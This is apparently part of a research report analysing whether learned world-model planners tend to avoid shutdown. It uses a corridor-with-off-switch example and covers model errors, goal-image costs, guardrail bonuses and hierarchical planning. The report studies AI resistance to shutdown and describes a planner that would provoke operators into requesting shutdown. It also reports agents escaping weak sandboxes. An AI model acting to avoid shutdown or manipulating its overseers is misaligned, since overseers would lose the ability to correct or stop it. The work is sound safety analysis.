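The corridor calculations so far have used a perfect world model. A real planner compares the outcomes its learned model predicts, and that model may predict too few outcomes, too many, or the wrong ones.

The theorems still apply, but to the model's outcome set, so they count copies among predicted outcomes. We can conclude that the machine really tends to stay switched on only if the model correctly represents which actions lead to the off state and roughly how many distinct outcomes are reachable by shutting down and by staying on.

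The corridor calculations below are original to this report. In them, the planner scores only the final state and uses a horizon of at least five steps, so with an accurate model it goes right with probability 0.9.

### How accurate the model has to be

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) gives one version of the missing premise. It proves that a planner's loss is controlled by the largest gap between predicted and true cost over all the plans the planner considers. Most training instead minimises the average prediction error.

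The same idea gives a guarantee for the corridor. Suppose the predicted score of every plan is within ε of its true score. The model can then reverse the order of the off state and the best room only if their rewards differ by at most 2ε. So the planner goes right with probability at least

$$0.9-2\varepsilon,$$

which is 80% for ε = 0.05. But one badly mispredicted plan is enough to make ε large, and a planner that searches harder considers more plans.

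A model with a large average error can still support good decisions. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 300 different action sequences from the same simulator state and compared the real results with the predicted ones. They split the prediction error into a part that all the sequences share and a part that differs between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the part that differs improved the ranking of plans more than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error.

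This makes sense at a fork, because an error that shifts the scores of left and right equally doesn't change the choice. It isn't a general rule, though, since correcting the shared part of the error worked better on two tasks in a separate test with LeWorldModel.

### Shutdowns missing from the training data

Suppose the model's training data includes no shutdowns, and the model predicts that after going left, the agent will still be at the fork and can carry on as before.

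With a five-step horizon, the planner now compares 14 final states. It can reach any of the nine rooms by going right immediately. If it goes left first, the model predicts that it will end at the fork or in one of the four corridor cells, depending on how long it waits before going right. It goes right if a room has the highest reward of the 14, which happens 64% of the time. The other 36% of the time, it goes left because it expects to wait there, but going left shuts it down.

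With a six-step horizon, going left once and then right also seems to reach a room in time, so it ties with going right immediately. If the planner breaks such ties with a coin toss, it shuts itself down 68% of the time.

The planner neither avoids nor seeks shutdown, whatever the reward of the off state, because none of its predicted outcomes includes that state. It would also have no reason to stop someone else from pressing the switch, unless the model predicted some other effect of the person's presence.

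Replanning can't correct this mistake, because a planner that has shut itself down makes no further observations.

A learned world model could plausibly fail to represent shutdown. Maes and colleagues warn in *stable-worldmodel* that contacts, occlusions and changes in physical parameters may be missing from the training data because they appear only under particular behaviours or conditions. Shutdown could easily be missing too, since a robot's recording often stops when the robot does. Even if the recording continues, a switched-off arm looks much like one holding still, so an encoder that sees single images may give both the same latent state.

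A designer can fix the gap by adding shutdowns to the training data. But a planner that can predict shutdown accurately meets the theorems' conditions. It compares all ten outcomes, and so avoids the off state 90% of the time.

### Rooms that share a latent state

An encoder discards information, some of which may distinguish one outcome from another. Suppose it merges the nine rooms into three latent states, each covering three rooms, and the objective assigns an independent reward to each latent state. The planner's model then has three outcomes on the right and one on the left, so the probability of going right falls from 0.9 to 0.75. The theorem's bound also falls to 3/4 of every orbit, because three swaps are available instead of nine.

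The agent can still physically reach all nine rooms, but the planner can't aim for a particular room within a group. The agent therefore has more power in the world than in the model, in the sense that it has more options in the world than the planner can use.

The probability that the planner goes right falls further, to 64%, if it learns the rewards by regression, because it then gives each latent state the average reward of its three rooms. Averages vary less than single draws, so the highest reward among the three latent states is usually lower.

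In the extreme case, the encoder maps everything to nearly the same vector. This happened when Min and colleagues removed the part of LeWorldModel's training that spreads latent states out. The prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, because a vector that barely changes is easy to predict, but the success rate fell on every task. At the fork, a planner using this model would score all plans alike, and its choice would depend on how it breaks ties.

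A planner can also fail because the predictor loses information that the encoder kept. To separate this problem from encoder errors, Min and colleagues scored the same 300 plans twice, once using the predicted final latent state and once using the latent state of the real final image. On a simulated arm task, the rank correlation between LeWorldModel's scores and the true distance to the goal was 0.46 with the predicted states and 0.98 with the encoded real images, so most of the error came from the predictor. On PushT, a block-pushing task, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.63. On a cube-moving task, both correlations were near zero, so accurate prediction alone would not have helped.

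Across the four tasks, the 30 best plans under one score included only about three or four of the 30 best under the other. Two random sets of 30 would share three on average. So a planner can compare hundreds of predicted outcomes that are very different from the ones that would actually happen.

### Models trained for one task

Some models omit outcomes because they were built for a single reward function. One example is DeepMind's MuZero, which learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without access to the rules. Its model is trained to predict rewards, values and good moves, and its latent states don't have to describe the board or screen.

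Grimm and colleagues formalised this idea in 2020 as value equivalence. For a chosen set of policies and value functions, a model is value-equivalent to the environment if looking one step ahead gives the same values in both. If the set is small, many models qualify, including ones that are wrong about everything else. Enlarging the set rules out more of them.

Suppose a corridor model is trained on a task that gives a reward of 1 for the third room and 0 for every other state. It can merge the off state and the other eight rooms into one zero-reward latent state without losing any information that matters for the task. The planner's model then has only two final outcomes, the third room and the zero-reward state. Going right can lead to either, and going left leads to the zero-reward state.

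A new objective can't direct this planner to the fifth room or make it prefer shutting down to entering a worthless room. If the worthless state gets the higher reward, left and right tie, because both can lead there. The nine swaps behind the 9/10 figure don't exist in this model, so the planner is much less retargetable than one with an accurate model.

A reward-free model such as LeWorldModel is trained without information about which outcomes will matter, so its training encourages it to represent whatever differences appear in the images. TD-MPC2 is an intermediate case because its latent states have to support predictions of both rewards and later latent states. When an agent is trained on 80 tasks, those states also have to keep features that matter to any of them.

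The theorems therefore fit general-purpose world models better than specialised ones. But a specialised planner isn't necessarily easier to switch off. The planner above always moves right on its original task, because the off state is worth 0 and the third room is worth 1. Low retargetability weakens the argument that most objectives favour staying on, but the planner's own objective may still favour it.

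### Outcomes that exist only in the model

A model can also predict outcomes that can't happen. Suppose its errors add 11 such outcomes to the right-hand side of the fork, each with its own random reward. The planner now compares 20 outcomes on the right with one on the left, and goes right with probability 20/21, or about 95%.

The planner overestimates its power in this case. At the fourth corridor cell, the expected reward of the best outcome is about 0.95 according to the model and 0.90 in reality. If every plan aimed at a nonexistent outcome ends in a random room, the planner gets an average reward of only about 0.69. So the errors make the planner more likely to avoid shutdown and reduce what it gains by doing so.

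Replanning could recover most of the loss. If the model is accurate one step ahead, the planner detects at the fourth cell that the outcome it planned for isn't there and picks the best real room instead, but by then it has already passed the off switch.

The result depends on where the errors are. If the eleven nonexistent outcomes were all on the left, the planner would go right only 43% of the time. Long and varied plans probably give a model more chances to be wrong, which suggests that errors will accumulate on the corridor side. But predictions may be erratic just after an unfamiliar shutdown, and a planner might then press the switch to reach an outcome that can't happen.

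Search makes errors in the world model more important than their frequency suggests. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains that an optimiser concentrates on action sequences that look good because of the model's errors. These sequences may be rare in the training data, so a model can do well in ordinary tests and still lead a planner to choose poor actions. *CriticJEPA* (2026) compares these sequences to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to make an image classifier give a confident wrong answer.

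Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens. They used the cross-entropy method with 300 action sequences per round and executed the current plan after every round to see whether it really reached the goal. One task, called Wall, requires the agent to pass through a door between two rooms. They tested DINO-WM on 148 Wall problems:

| Rounds of search | Plans that reached the goal |
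|---:|---:|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted cost kept falling as the success rate dropped. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that a plan from an earlier round had solved. In one example, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but the plan left it on the wrong side of the wall.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and search method. In seven of them, the planner ended its search failing on between 14% and 68% of the problems it had solved earlier in the search. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%, so longer search often does little harm.

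The cause on Wall was a mismatch in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned from both, and the search exploited the discrepancy by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success after 30 rounds rose to 82%.

Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, varied the amount of search at one point in an episode and kept it the same afterwards. With 4, 8 and 12 plan updates, the planner succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases. In one of the cases that changed, a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7 succeeded, but a longer search found a plan with a predicted cost of 10.3 that failed. This is much weaker evidence than the Wall result because both changes occurred in the same scene and Chen doesn't identify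 the cause.

These experiments complicate the earlier finding that more search lowers the chance of shutdown in the corridor to 1 in 10. More search brings the planner closer to the best choice according to its model. For that choice, the chance of shutdown is 1 in 21 with the eleven extra outcomes above, and it could be almost anything with other errors.

Not every planner has this problem. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task that requires swinging a jointed pendulum upright. It suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step probably prevented the planner from exploiting its model. Replanning also helped on Wall, where the standard planner reached 88% when allowed to replan once. However, each search in that test stopped after 10 rounds, before the plans got worse.

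### Errors that grow with depth

Because most world models build each prediction on the last, an early error can affect every later prediction. Feng and colleagues measured this effect in LeWorldModel. On PushT, the average error was 0.031 over the first 5 predicted steps, 0.097 over the first 10 and 0.185 over the first 15. The error grew more slowly on the simulated-arm task, where the average over the first 15 steps was twice the average over the first 5.

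One proposed model predicts a sequence of future states at once, without feeding its predictions back in as inputs. This roughly halved the 15-step prediction error on PushT, to 0.095.

The effect of compounding error on the choice at the fork depends on the form the error takes. Distant predictions may become blurred. When a model that minimises squared error is unsure which of several things will happen, its best prediction is their average. Min and colleagues show the same effect for differences between plans. A model that is partly wrong about how two plans' results differ can reduce its training error by predicting a smaller difference.

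Suppose the predicted score of every room keeps only a fraction q of its distance from the average at each step, while the off state stays easy to predict because nothing happens there. The probability of going right is then

$$P(\text{right})=0.5+0.4\,q^H.$$

| Horizon H | Perfect model | q = 0.98 | q = 0.9 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

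The formula closely resembles the one for a discounted agent, 0.5 + 0.4γ⁴. Blurred predictions make a planner act as if it discounted future rewards, even though its objective contains no discount. They also reverse the usual effect of a longer horizon, because the rooms become harder to tell apart as the planner looks further ahead. At a long enough horizon, all the rooms look average and the planner treats the nine options as one.

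If the model instead predicts nine distinct rooms but confuses which is which, the planner still has nine chances to beat the off state. It still goes right 90% of the time, but then ends up in the wrong room.

Current models seem to remain useful well beyond the horizons that planners normally use. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested whether a model ranked an expert's next actions above 100 random alternatives. With five-step predictions, the ranking was reliable only for targets 5 to 10 steps away, while the robot tasks took 16 to 53 steps.

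Success fell with distance to the target mostly because the planner stopped predicting too early, rather than because the model's errors compounded. When Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from 5 to 20 steps away. When they let the learned model predict as far as the target, its rankings stayed reliable at 20 steps, the furthest they tested in that comparison. In full tasks with replanning, predicting as far as the goal raised success from 30% to 47%.

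*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* reaches a similar conclusion for a reproduction of LeWorldModel. The model's prediction error 75 steps ahead was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, while the planning horizon was just 25 steps. In principle, compounding error limits the influence of distant options, but in these systems the planning horizon often ends before the model's predictions become uninformative.

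### Why inaccurate models favour short horizons

Model accuracy can also affect the horizon a designer chooses. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains why a planner with an inaccurate model can do better by planning less far ahead, even when computing time is unlimited.

They distinguish the discount rate that measures the agent's real performance, γ_eval, from a lower discount rate γ that the agent uses for planning. With a known reward function and n samples of each action's result in each state, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

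$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{R,\gamma}|}{\delta}}.$$

R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_{R,γ}| is the number of policies that are optimal in some environment with the same rewards. The first term is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and it shrinks as γ approaches γ_eval. The second term is the loss from planning with a model built from limited data, and it grows with γ.

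The second term grows partly because a far-sighted planner has more policies to choose from. If γ = 0 and no rewards tie, the only policy that can be optimal is the one that takes the highest immediate reward in every state. As γ approaches 1, almost any policy can be optimal in some environment. A far-sighted planner can therefore overfit to chance patterns in the data, much as an overly flexible statistical model does.

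Jiang and colleagues tested this in 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, using γ_eval = 0.99. The best planning discount was well below 0.99 on average and rose as they gave the planner more data. They found the same pattern with tree search in a larger problem, where an intermediate search depth was best and more samples made deeper search worthwhile.

These models stored explicit transition probabilities, and today's neural networks may not follow the same bound. But if designers tune horizons for performance, they will tend to choose longer horizons for better models. In the corridor with discounted rewards, raising the planning discount from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the probability of going right from 55% to 76%. Collecting more data could therefore make a planner more inclined to avoid shutdown, even if its objective stays the same.

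### Penalties for unfamiliar states

Boyalakuntla and colleagues penalise unfamiliar states through their terminal value. A designer can also apply such a penalty to the world model's predictions by training several models and lowering a plan's score wherever they disagree. When Tian and colleagues did this with five predictors on Wall, the success rate after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 61%.

If shutdowns are rare in the training data, such a penalty could make a planner avoid the off state whatever its goal. This is an inference from how the penalties work. Tian and colleagues tested their penalty on goal-reaching tasks without an off switch.

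Suppose the planner subtracts a penalty β from the score of the off state. It now shuts down only if the off state beats the best room by more than β, which happens with probability

$$P(\text{off})=\frac{(1-\beta)^{10}}{10}.$$

The table compares this chance of shutdown with the chance when the same penalty falls on the rooms instead.

| Penalty β | On the off state | On all nine rooms |
|---:|---:|---:|
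| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 3.5% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 60% |

Even a modest penalty on the off state nearly eliminates shutdown. If β is 1 or more, the planner never chooses shutdown, even when the objective gives the off state the maximum reward and every room nothing. The planner is then no longer retargetable with respect to shutdown. It avoids shutdown because of the penalty, which stays fixed when the objective is permuted, so the theorems would neither predict nor explain this behavior.

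However, the penalty has to detect that shutdown is unfamiliar. If five models all predicted "no change" after going left, they would agree, and the planner would receive no warning. Tian and colleagues found a similar weakness in scores that judge a plan by its predicted states. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best such score reached only 0.56 at telling failed plans from successful ones on Wall, because the failed plans also ended in familiar-looking predictions.

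Their own remedy, the round-trip check, tests for a different kind of inconsistency. A small network estimates which actions would have produced the predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match. The check compares only the total of each block of five actions, because the individual actions can't be recovered from the states at the start and end of the block. It raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model.

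A check of this kind could penalise shutdown at the fork even when the model predicts no change. The network would receive two identical states and infer that the agent did nothing, while the plan contains the action "left". This mismatch would lower the score of going left, so a planner that had been indifferent to the off switch would start to avoid it. This too is an inference, and it depends on the network treating an unchanged scene as evidence of inaction.

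## Goal-image costs and fixed safety terms

So far, every objective in the corridor example has given each state its own unrelated reward. Users of latent planners instead supply a goal picture, and planners such as Sun and Zhu's score each plan by the squared distance between its final latent state and the picture's. In LeWorldModel, the user's choice of picture therefore sets 192 numbers, which determine the cost of every state. A designer may also add terms that stay the same whatever the picture shows, such as the guardrails that LeCun proposes.

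Both practices leave far fewer possible objectives than the theorems assume, which can raise or lower the 9/10 figure. The corridor calculations below are original to this report. In most of them, the planner has an accurate model, scores only the final state and looks at least five steps ahead.

### Why a permuted cost usually has no goal

Turner and Tadepalli's second condition for a decision procedure to be retargetable (Definition 3.5) is that every permuted objective must be one the procedure could receive. Rewards that can be set independently for each state always meet this condition, but distances to a goal usually don't, because moving the goal closer to one state also changes its distance from all the others.

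Suppose the latent state is a single number, with the off state at 0 and the rooms at 1 to 9. The table shows the costs for a goal at 3, the same costs with the values for the off state and room 3 swapped, and the costs for a goal at 0.

| | Off | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Goal at 3 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
| After the swap | 0 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
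| Goal at 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 49 | 64 | 81 |

No goal produces the swapped costs. They give the off state a cost of 0, so the goal would have to be at 0, but a goal at 0 has quite different costs.

A goal at 3.3 has ten different costs, which can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. Only two of those orders come from goals, those of 3.3 itself and of its mirror image, 5.7. The ten costs of a goal g add up to 82.5 + 10(g − 4.5)², and reordering them doesn't change the total, so any goal that produces one of these orders must be as far from 4.5 as 3.3 is.

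When the set of allowed objectives, Θ, is restricted like this, Turner and Tadepalli count only the permutations that fall inside it, which they call the "orbit inside Θ". For the goal at 3.3, this orbit has two members. The mirror image of a goal that favours the off state always favours room 9, so the theorem still applies, but with one permutation instead of nine. It guarantees only that going right does at least as well in half of each orbit.

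The guarantee depends on how the ten final latent states are arranged:

| Arrangement | Usable permutations n | Guaranteed share of each orbit |
|---|---:|---:|
| All equally far from one another | 9 | 9/10 |
| Evenly spaced on a line | 1 | 1/2 |
| Off state at 0, rooms at 8.1, 8.2, … 8.9 | 0 | None |

The first arrangement needs at least nine dimensions, which real latent spaces have. 192 adjustable numbers are usually enough to rank ten latent states in any order, but not to produce every permutation of the costs of the 300 plans that LeWorldModel's planner compares in each round of search. Many vectors in the latent space also don't correspond to any picture. Bansal and colleagues train their planner only on goals that appear within the next five action blocks of the same recording, so each goal is a scene that a machine reached.

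### Counting goals instead

A direct count is more useful here than a permutation argument. The planner chooses the plan that ends nearest to the goal, so each goal favours the action that leads to the nearest reachable latent state. The chance of shutdown is therefore

$$P(\text{off})=P\big(\text{the off state is the reachable latent state nearest to } z_g\big).$$

For the evenly spaced line, suppose that goals are uniformly distributed from −0.5 to 9.5. The off state is nearest to every goal below 0.5, which is 1 unit of the 10, so 10% of goals favour shutdown. Each room is nearest to another 10%, which matches the original nine-to-one count.

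Now suppose the rooms lie at 8.1 to 8.9 and goals are uniform from 0 to 9. The boundary between the off state and the nearest room is at 4.05, so shutdown is optimal for 4.05/9 = 45% of goals. Rooms still outnumber the off state nine to one, but the room at 8.1 is optimal for nearly 46% of goals and the other eight rooms together for only the remaining 9%. Adding a million more rooms between 8.1 and 8.9 would leave the off state's share at 45%.

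The range of goals also affects the off state's share. If goals extend a distance L beyond each end of the ten evenly spaced positions, that share depends on whether the off state is at one end of the line or between the ends.

| Extra range L | Off state at one end | Off state in the middle |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 29% | 5% |
| 20 | 42% | 2% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 0% |

Users often want something that takes longer than one planning horizon, so goals far outside the reachable range are common. For these goals, the planner only ever chooses among the outermost reachable states. A switched-off robot looks much like one holding still, so its latent state probably lies near that of the current scene, surrounded by the results of other plans. Distant goals would then rarely favour shutdown. An exception is a task in which every available plan first leads away from the goal.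 Holding still and switching off then look like the best options.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) summarises a related objection by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argues that such tendencies depend on how one specifies the distribution of goals. Gallow does find a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later, but none towards survival as such. The bunched rooms show how much the distribution can matter, since moving the latent states and goals raises the chance of shutdown from 10% to 45% without changing the agent's physical options.

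If every goal is a picture of a state that the planner can reach exactly, the arrangement of the latent states doesn't matter. With one picture for each of the ten final states, one goal in ten favours shutdown. One can then permute the pictures instead of the costs. Turner and Tadepalli give a similar example, in which Pac-Man receives a number from 1 to 6, goes to the ghost if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes his choice, so the theorem applies with n = 5. For the ten pictures, it applies with n = 9.

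But the share of goals that favour shutdown then equals the share of the user's pictures that show the robot switched off. That share could be zero, or it could be half if, for example, the robot spends its nights switched off.

### Rewards built from features

Many objectives add up values for a few features of the outcome, which places them between a freely chosen reward for every state and a single goal image. For example, Turner and Tadepalli use an objective for Montezuma's Revenge that gives a value to each of the four kinds of item. They remark that typical reward functions over individual screens would look like random noise to a person. Objectives built from features are easier to write and make it easier to train competent agents.

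Permuting the four values always gives another allowed objective, so this family meets the second condition. An orbit contains at most 24 objectives, far fewer than the number of ways to permute rewards over screens. As described earlier, the guarantee for leaving the first room is three quarters.

A weaker agent in Turner and Tadepalli's paper can explore only the first three rooms beyond the starting one. It can leave to get a sword, or a sword and a key. They note that if such an agent stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping those two values makes it leave. That gives n = 1 and a guarantee of one half. The guarantee understates the tendency here. An exact planner with positive values for all the items would always leave, because a sword and a key together are worth more than a key alone.

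The result has two gaps. Turner and Tadepalli state their proposition for all item values, but the conclusion of their proof covers only positive values. An objective that gives every item a value of zero also can't be retargeted, because permuting four zeros changes nothing. If the agent stays in the first room by default, it will stay there under every permutation of that objective.

In the corridor, the result depends on whether the off state has a feature of its own. Suppose three rooms are red, three green and three blue, and the objective gives a value to each colour. If the off state also has its own value, drawn from the same distribution, the planner goes right three times in four, as it did when an encoder merged the rooms into three latent states.

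If being switched off earns nothing, as an empty inventory does, and the three colours have independent values that are equally likely to be positive or negative, the planner shuts down only when all three values are negative. That happens one time in eight. If all three are positive, it never shuts down. An objective that only rewards getting things done may therefore favour staying on more strongly than a random objective does.

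A goal-image cost is itself a special case of this family. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$-\lVert z-z_g\rVert^2 = 2\,z_g\cdot z-\lVert z\rVert^2-\lVert z_g\rVert^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect which plan the planner chooses. The rest is a weighted sum of 193 features: the 192 entries of the latent state and its squared length. The goal image sets the coefficients of the 192 entries, but the coefficient of the squared length is always −1. This fixed coefficient breaks the symmetry among coefficients that the Montezuma's Revenge result relies on.

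### The case for guardrails

LeCun's guardrails are also fixed terms in the cost. In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He made the same contrast in a Paris talk, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples, which can't cover every situation. According to an unsigned episode summary by Stellar Moments, LeCun argues that nobody can guarantee a language model's behaviour because its training covers only a tiny subset of possible prompts, whereas guardrails would constrain the system whenever it runs.

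The guardrail is an advantage for a planner because it applies to every plan the search considers, including plans for situations nobody foresaw. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a report on a conference session, describes LeCun as expecting such systems to be safe by construction. He compares the risk to that of flying, which engineers and regulators have made safe through careful work. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that he has raised $1.03 billion for his company, AMI, which says it wants its systems to be "controllable and safe".

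Most recently, in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he discussed the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and OpenAI had put them in badly designed sandboxes (closed environments for testing software). He called such incidents "totally preventable".

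The theorems also concern agents that optimize their objectives correctly. A corridor planner that avoids shutdown nine times in ten may be working as designed. Both sides can therefore agree that the design of the objective is what matters, but it remains an open question whether a fixed safety term can prevent shutdown avoidance.

### What a bonus for shutdown does

The simplest guardrail for the corridor adds a bonus b to the score of the off state, whatever the goal. This term is an illustration, and the sources above don't attribute it to LeCun.

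With the original uniform rewards, the planner now shuts down if r + b exceeds m, the best of the nine room rewards. The chance that all nine rooms fall below a number x between 0 and 1 is x⁹. If r is greater than 1 − b, then r + b is greater than 1 and the off state always wins, which happens with probability b. Otherwise, one averages x⁹ over the remaining values of r:

$$P(\text{off})=\int_b^1 x^9\,dx+b=\frac{1-b^{10}}{10}+b,$$

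and so

$$P(\text{right})=0.9-b+\frac{b^{10}}{10}.$$

For b = 0.5, the last term is about 0.0001, and the probability of going right is 0.40. For b = 1, the probability is 0.9 − 1 + 0.1 = 0. A bonus of b = 0.4 makes the two actions about equally likely.

Adding rooms does little to offset the bonus b. Even with unlimited rooms, the best one is worth 1 and the planner goes right with probability 1 − b, so a bonus of 0.5 would still lead to shutdown half the time.

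Permuting the rewards doesn't change a fixed bonus, just as it doesn't change the earlier penalties for unfamiliar states. A large enough guardrail of this kind therefore makes the planner non-retargetable, and Turner and Tadepalli list non-retargetable decision-making among the cases where their results don't apply.

### Choosing the size of the bonus

A designer has to know the scale of the task's rewards to choose b. If rewards run from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a bonus of 0.5 lowers the probability of going right only from 0.9 to 0.85.

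Goal-image costs make this harder because their scale varies from goal to goal. If we subtract b from the cost of the off state on the same evenly spaced line, with goals from −0.5 to 9.5, the planner still goes right for 87.5% of goals at b = 0.5 and for 45% at b = 25. It shuts down for every goal only when b reaches 90, because a goal at 9.5 makes the off state 90 units worse than the nearest room.

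The scaling of the distance also matters. Bansal and colleagues divide the squared distance by the number of latent dimensions. With 192 dimensions, a given bonus would count for 192 times as much relative to the distance term as it would without the division.

For a planner that adds up rewards, the effect of the off-state bonus also depends on whether the planner receives it once or at every step. At H = 5, such a planner goes right 58% of the time without a bonus. A one-off bonus of 0.5 lowers this to 48%, and a bonus of 0.5 per step lowers it to about 10%. At H = 100, the one-off bonus lowers the figure only from 88.4% to 87.9%. Lengthening the horizon without changing a one-off bonus therefore weakens its effect.

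### When the bonus is too large

A bonus of 1 makes the corridor planner accept shutdown but also makes it useless, because it turns itself off at the first step whatever its task. If the switch had to be pressed by a person, a planner whose world model predicted people's reactions might look for ways to make someone press it.

Smaller bonuses cause both problems. The planner shuts itself down when the value of the task minus the value of being off is less than b, and avoids shutdown when the difference is greater than b. It therefore still avoids shutdown on the tasks where it has most to gain by staying on. To make the planner indifferent on every task, the bonus would have to equal m − r, which changes with the objective and so isn't a fixed term.

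A designer could give the bonus only after an operator asks for shutdown. With b = 1, the planner would then do its task until someone asked and shut down afterwards. This works as long as the planner can't influence the request. If it can, it would try to provoke the request, because a plan that does so and then shuts down scores at least 1, while no room scores more than 1.

Shutdown isn't always the safe choice either. Turner and Tadepalli point out that we may want a well-aligned robot, such as one that makes maps, to prevent its own deactivation.

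### When the term misreads a latent state

A guardrail in a latent planner has to detect shutdown from a predicted latent state, and encoder errors can make it do so incorrectly. If the guardrail misses the off state entirely, the planner goes right 90% of the time, as it did without the bonus.

False alarms are harder to deal with, because the planner searches for high scores. Suppose b = 1 and the guardrail mistakes each room for the off state with probability q, independently. Any such room also gets the bonus and therefore beats every room without one. If there are N of these rooms, the off state has the highest reward among the N + 1 candidates with probability 1/(N + 1). Averaging over N gives

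$$P(\text{off})=\frac{1-(1-q)^{10}}{10q}.$$

The same calculation works for a corridor that leads to 99 rooms. The table shows how often each planner goes right. A perfect guardrail would reduce this rate to zero.

| Chance of misreading a room | 9 rooms | 99 rooms |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 4% | 37% |
| 5% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 35% | 90% |

The more rooms there are, the more likely it is that the guardrail makes a mistake the planner can use. With 99 rooms, a 1% error rate makes the planner avoid shutdown more than a third of the time, even though that rate might look excellent in an ordinary test.

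Some existing planners already have a fixed term, but it is meant to guard against model errors. Bansal and colleagues estimate how likely each block of actions would be in the recordings, given the recent latent states. During training, they penalise blocks that are less likely than about 95% of real ones, whatever the goal is. Like a penalty on unfamiliar states, this could discourage shutdown for every goal if nobody in the recordings ever presses the off switch, and so work against a term meant to allow shutdown. The penalty applies only during training, whereas LeCun's guardrails would remain in the cost each time the machine plans.

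## Hierarchical planners and subgoals

A planner can also get its goal from another planner. In a hierarchical system, a coarser upper level predicts states on the way to the final goal, and the lower level aims for one of these states as its subgoal.

Splitting a planner into levels makes it less clear what the theorems apply to. The lower level may plan only a few steps ahead and never receive the user's goal, so the machine can seem short-sighted from that level's settings. The upper level plans much further ahead but doesn't control the motors. Whether the machine avoids shutdown depends on both levels and on how well the lower level follows the upper level's subgoals.

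The corridor calculations below are original to this report. They assume independent uniform rewards, accurate models and exhaustive search unless stated otherwise.

### Planning from the top down

*H-JEPA* stacks up to four world models, each with its own encoder and predictor. The lowest is a LeWorldModel whose steps each cover 5 environment steps, and the step length doubles at each higher level, to 10, 20 and 40. Each upper encoder turns the latent state of the level below into a new latent state. Another network compresses two consecutive lower-level actions into four numbers, called a macro-action.

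One of the test tasks is a maze that a four-legged robot has to walk through. With three levels, a planning cycle starts like this:

1. The planner encodes the current image and the goal image at all three levels.
2. Level 3 searches for five macro-actions, covering 100 environment steps, that bring the predicted final state as close as possible to the goal.
3. The first predicted state in that plan, 20 environment steps ahead, becomes the subgoal for level 2.
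4. Level 2 plans two steps towards it, and the first state it predicts becomes the subgoal for level 1.
5. Level 1 plans two blocks of five actions towards that subgoal. The robot executes both blocks and the cycle starts again.

The top level scores its plans by the same squared distance to the goal as LeWorldModel, but in its own latent space. Each lower level ℓ instead minimises its distance to the subgoal from above:

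$$C_\ell=\lVert E^{(\ell+1)}(\hat z^{(\ell)}_{2})-\hat z^{(\ell+1)}_{1}\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the state that level ℓ predicts after two of its own steps, encoded by the level above. The second term is the subgoal. The lower level therefore compares its plans in the upper level's latent space, so information that the upper encoder discards can't affect the comparison.

The table shows success rates on 50 tasks per environment, averaged over three training runs.

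| Task | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Robot in a maze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| Four rooms with doors | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Moving a cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (PushT) | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

Three levels work best on every task except PushT. PushT is probably an exception because its recordings are short and deeper hierarchies need longer training clips. The four-level model could use only 14% as many clips as the single-level one.

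### Other sources of subgoals

In an earlier system called HWM, all levels share one latent space. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a real robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, given only a picture of the final scene. A single-level planner never succeeded, because the arm has to move away from its final position to fetch the object. The two-level planner succeeded in 70% of trials with a cup and 60% with a box. Zhang and colleagues also shorten the upper level's horizon as the task goes on, which should reduce the procrastination described earlier.

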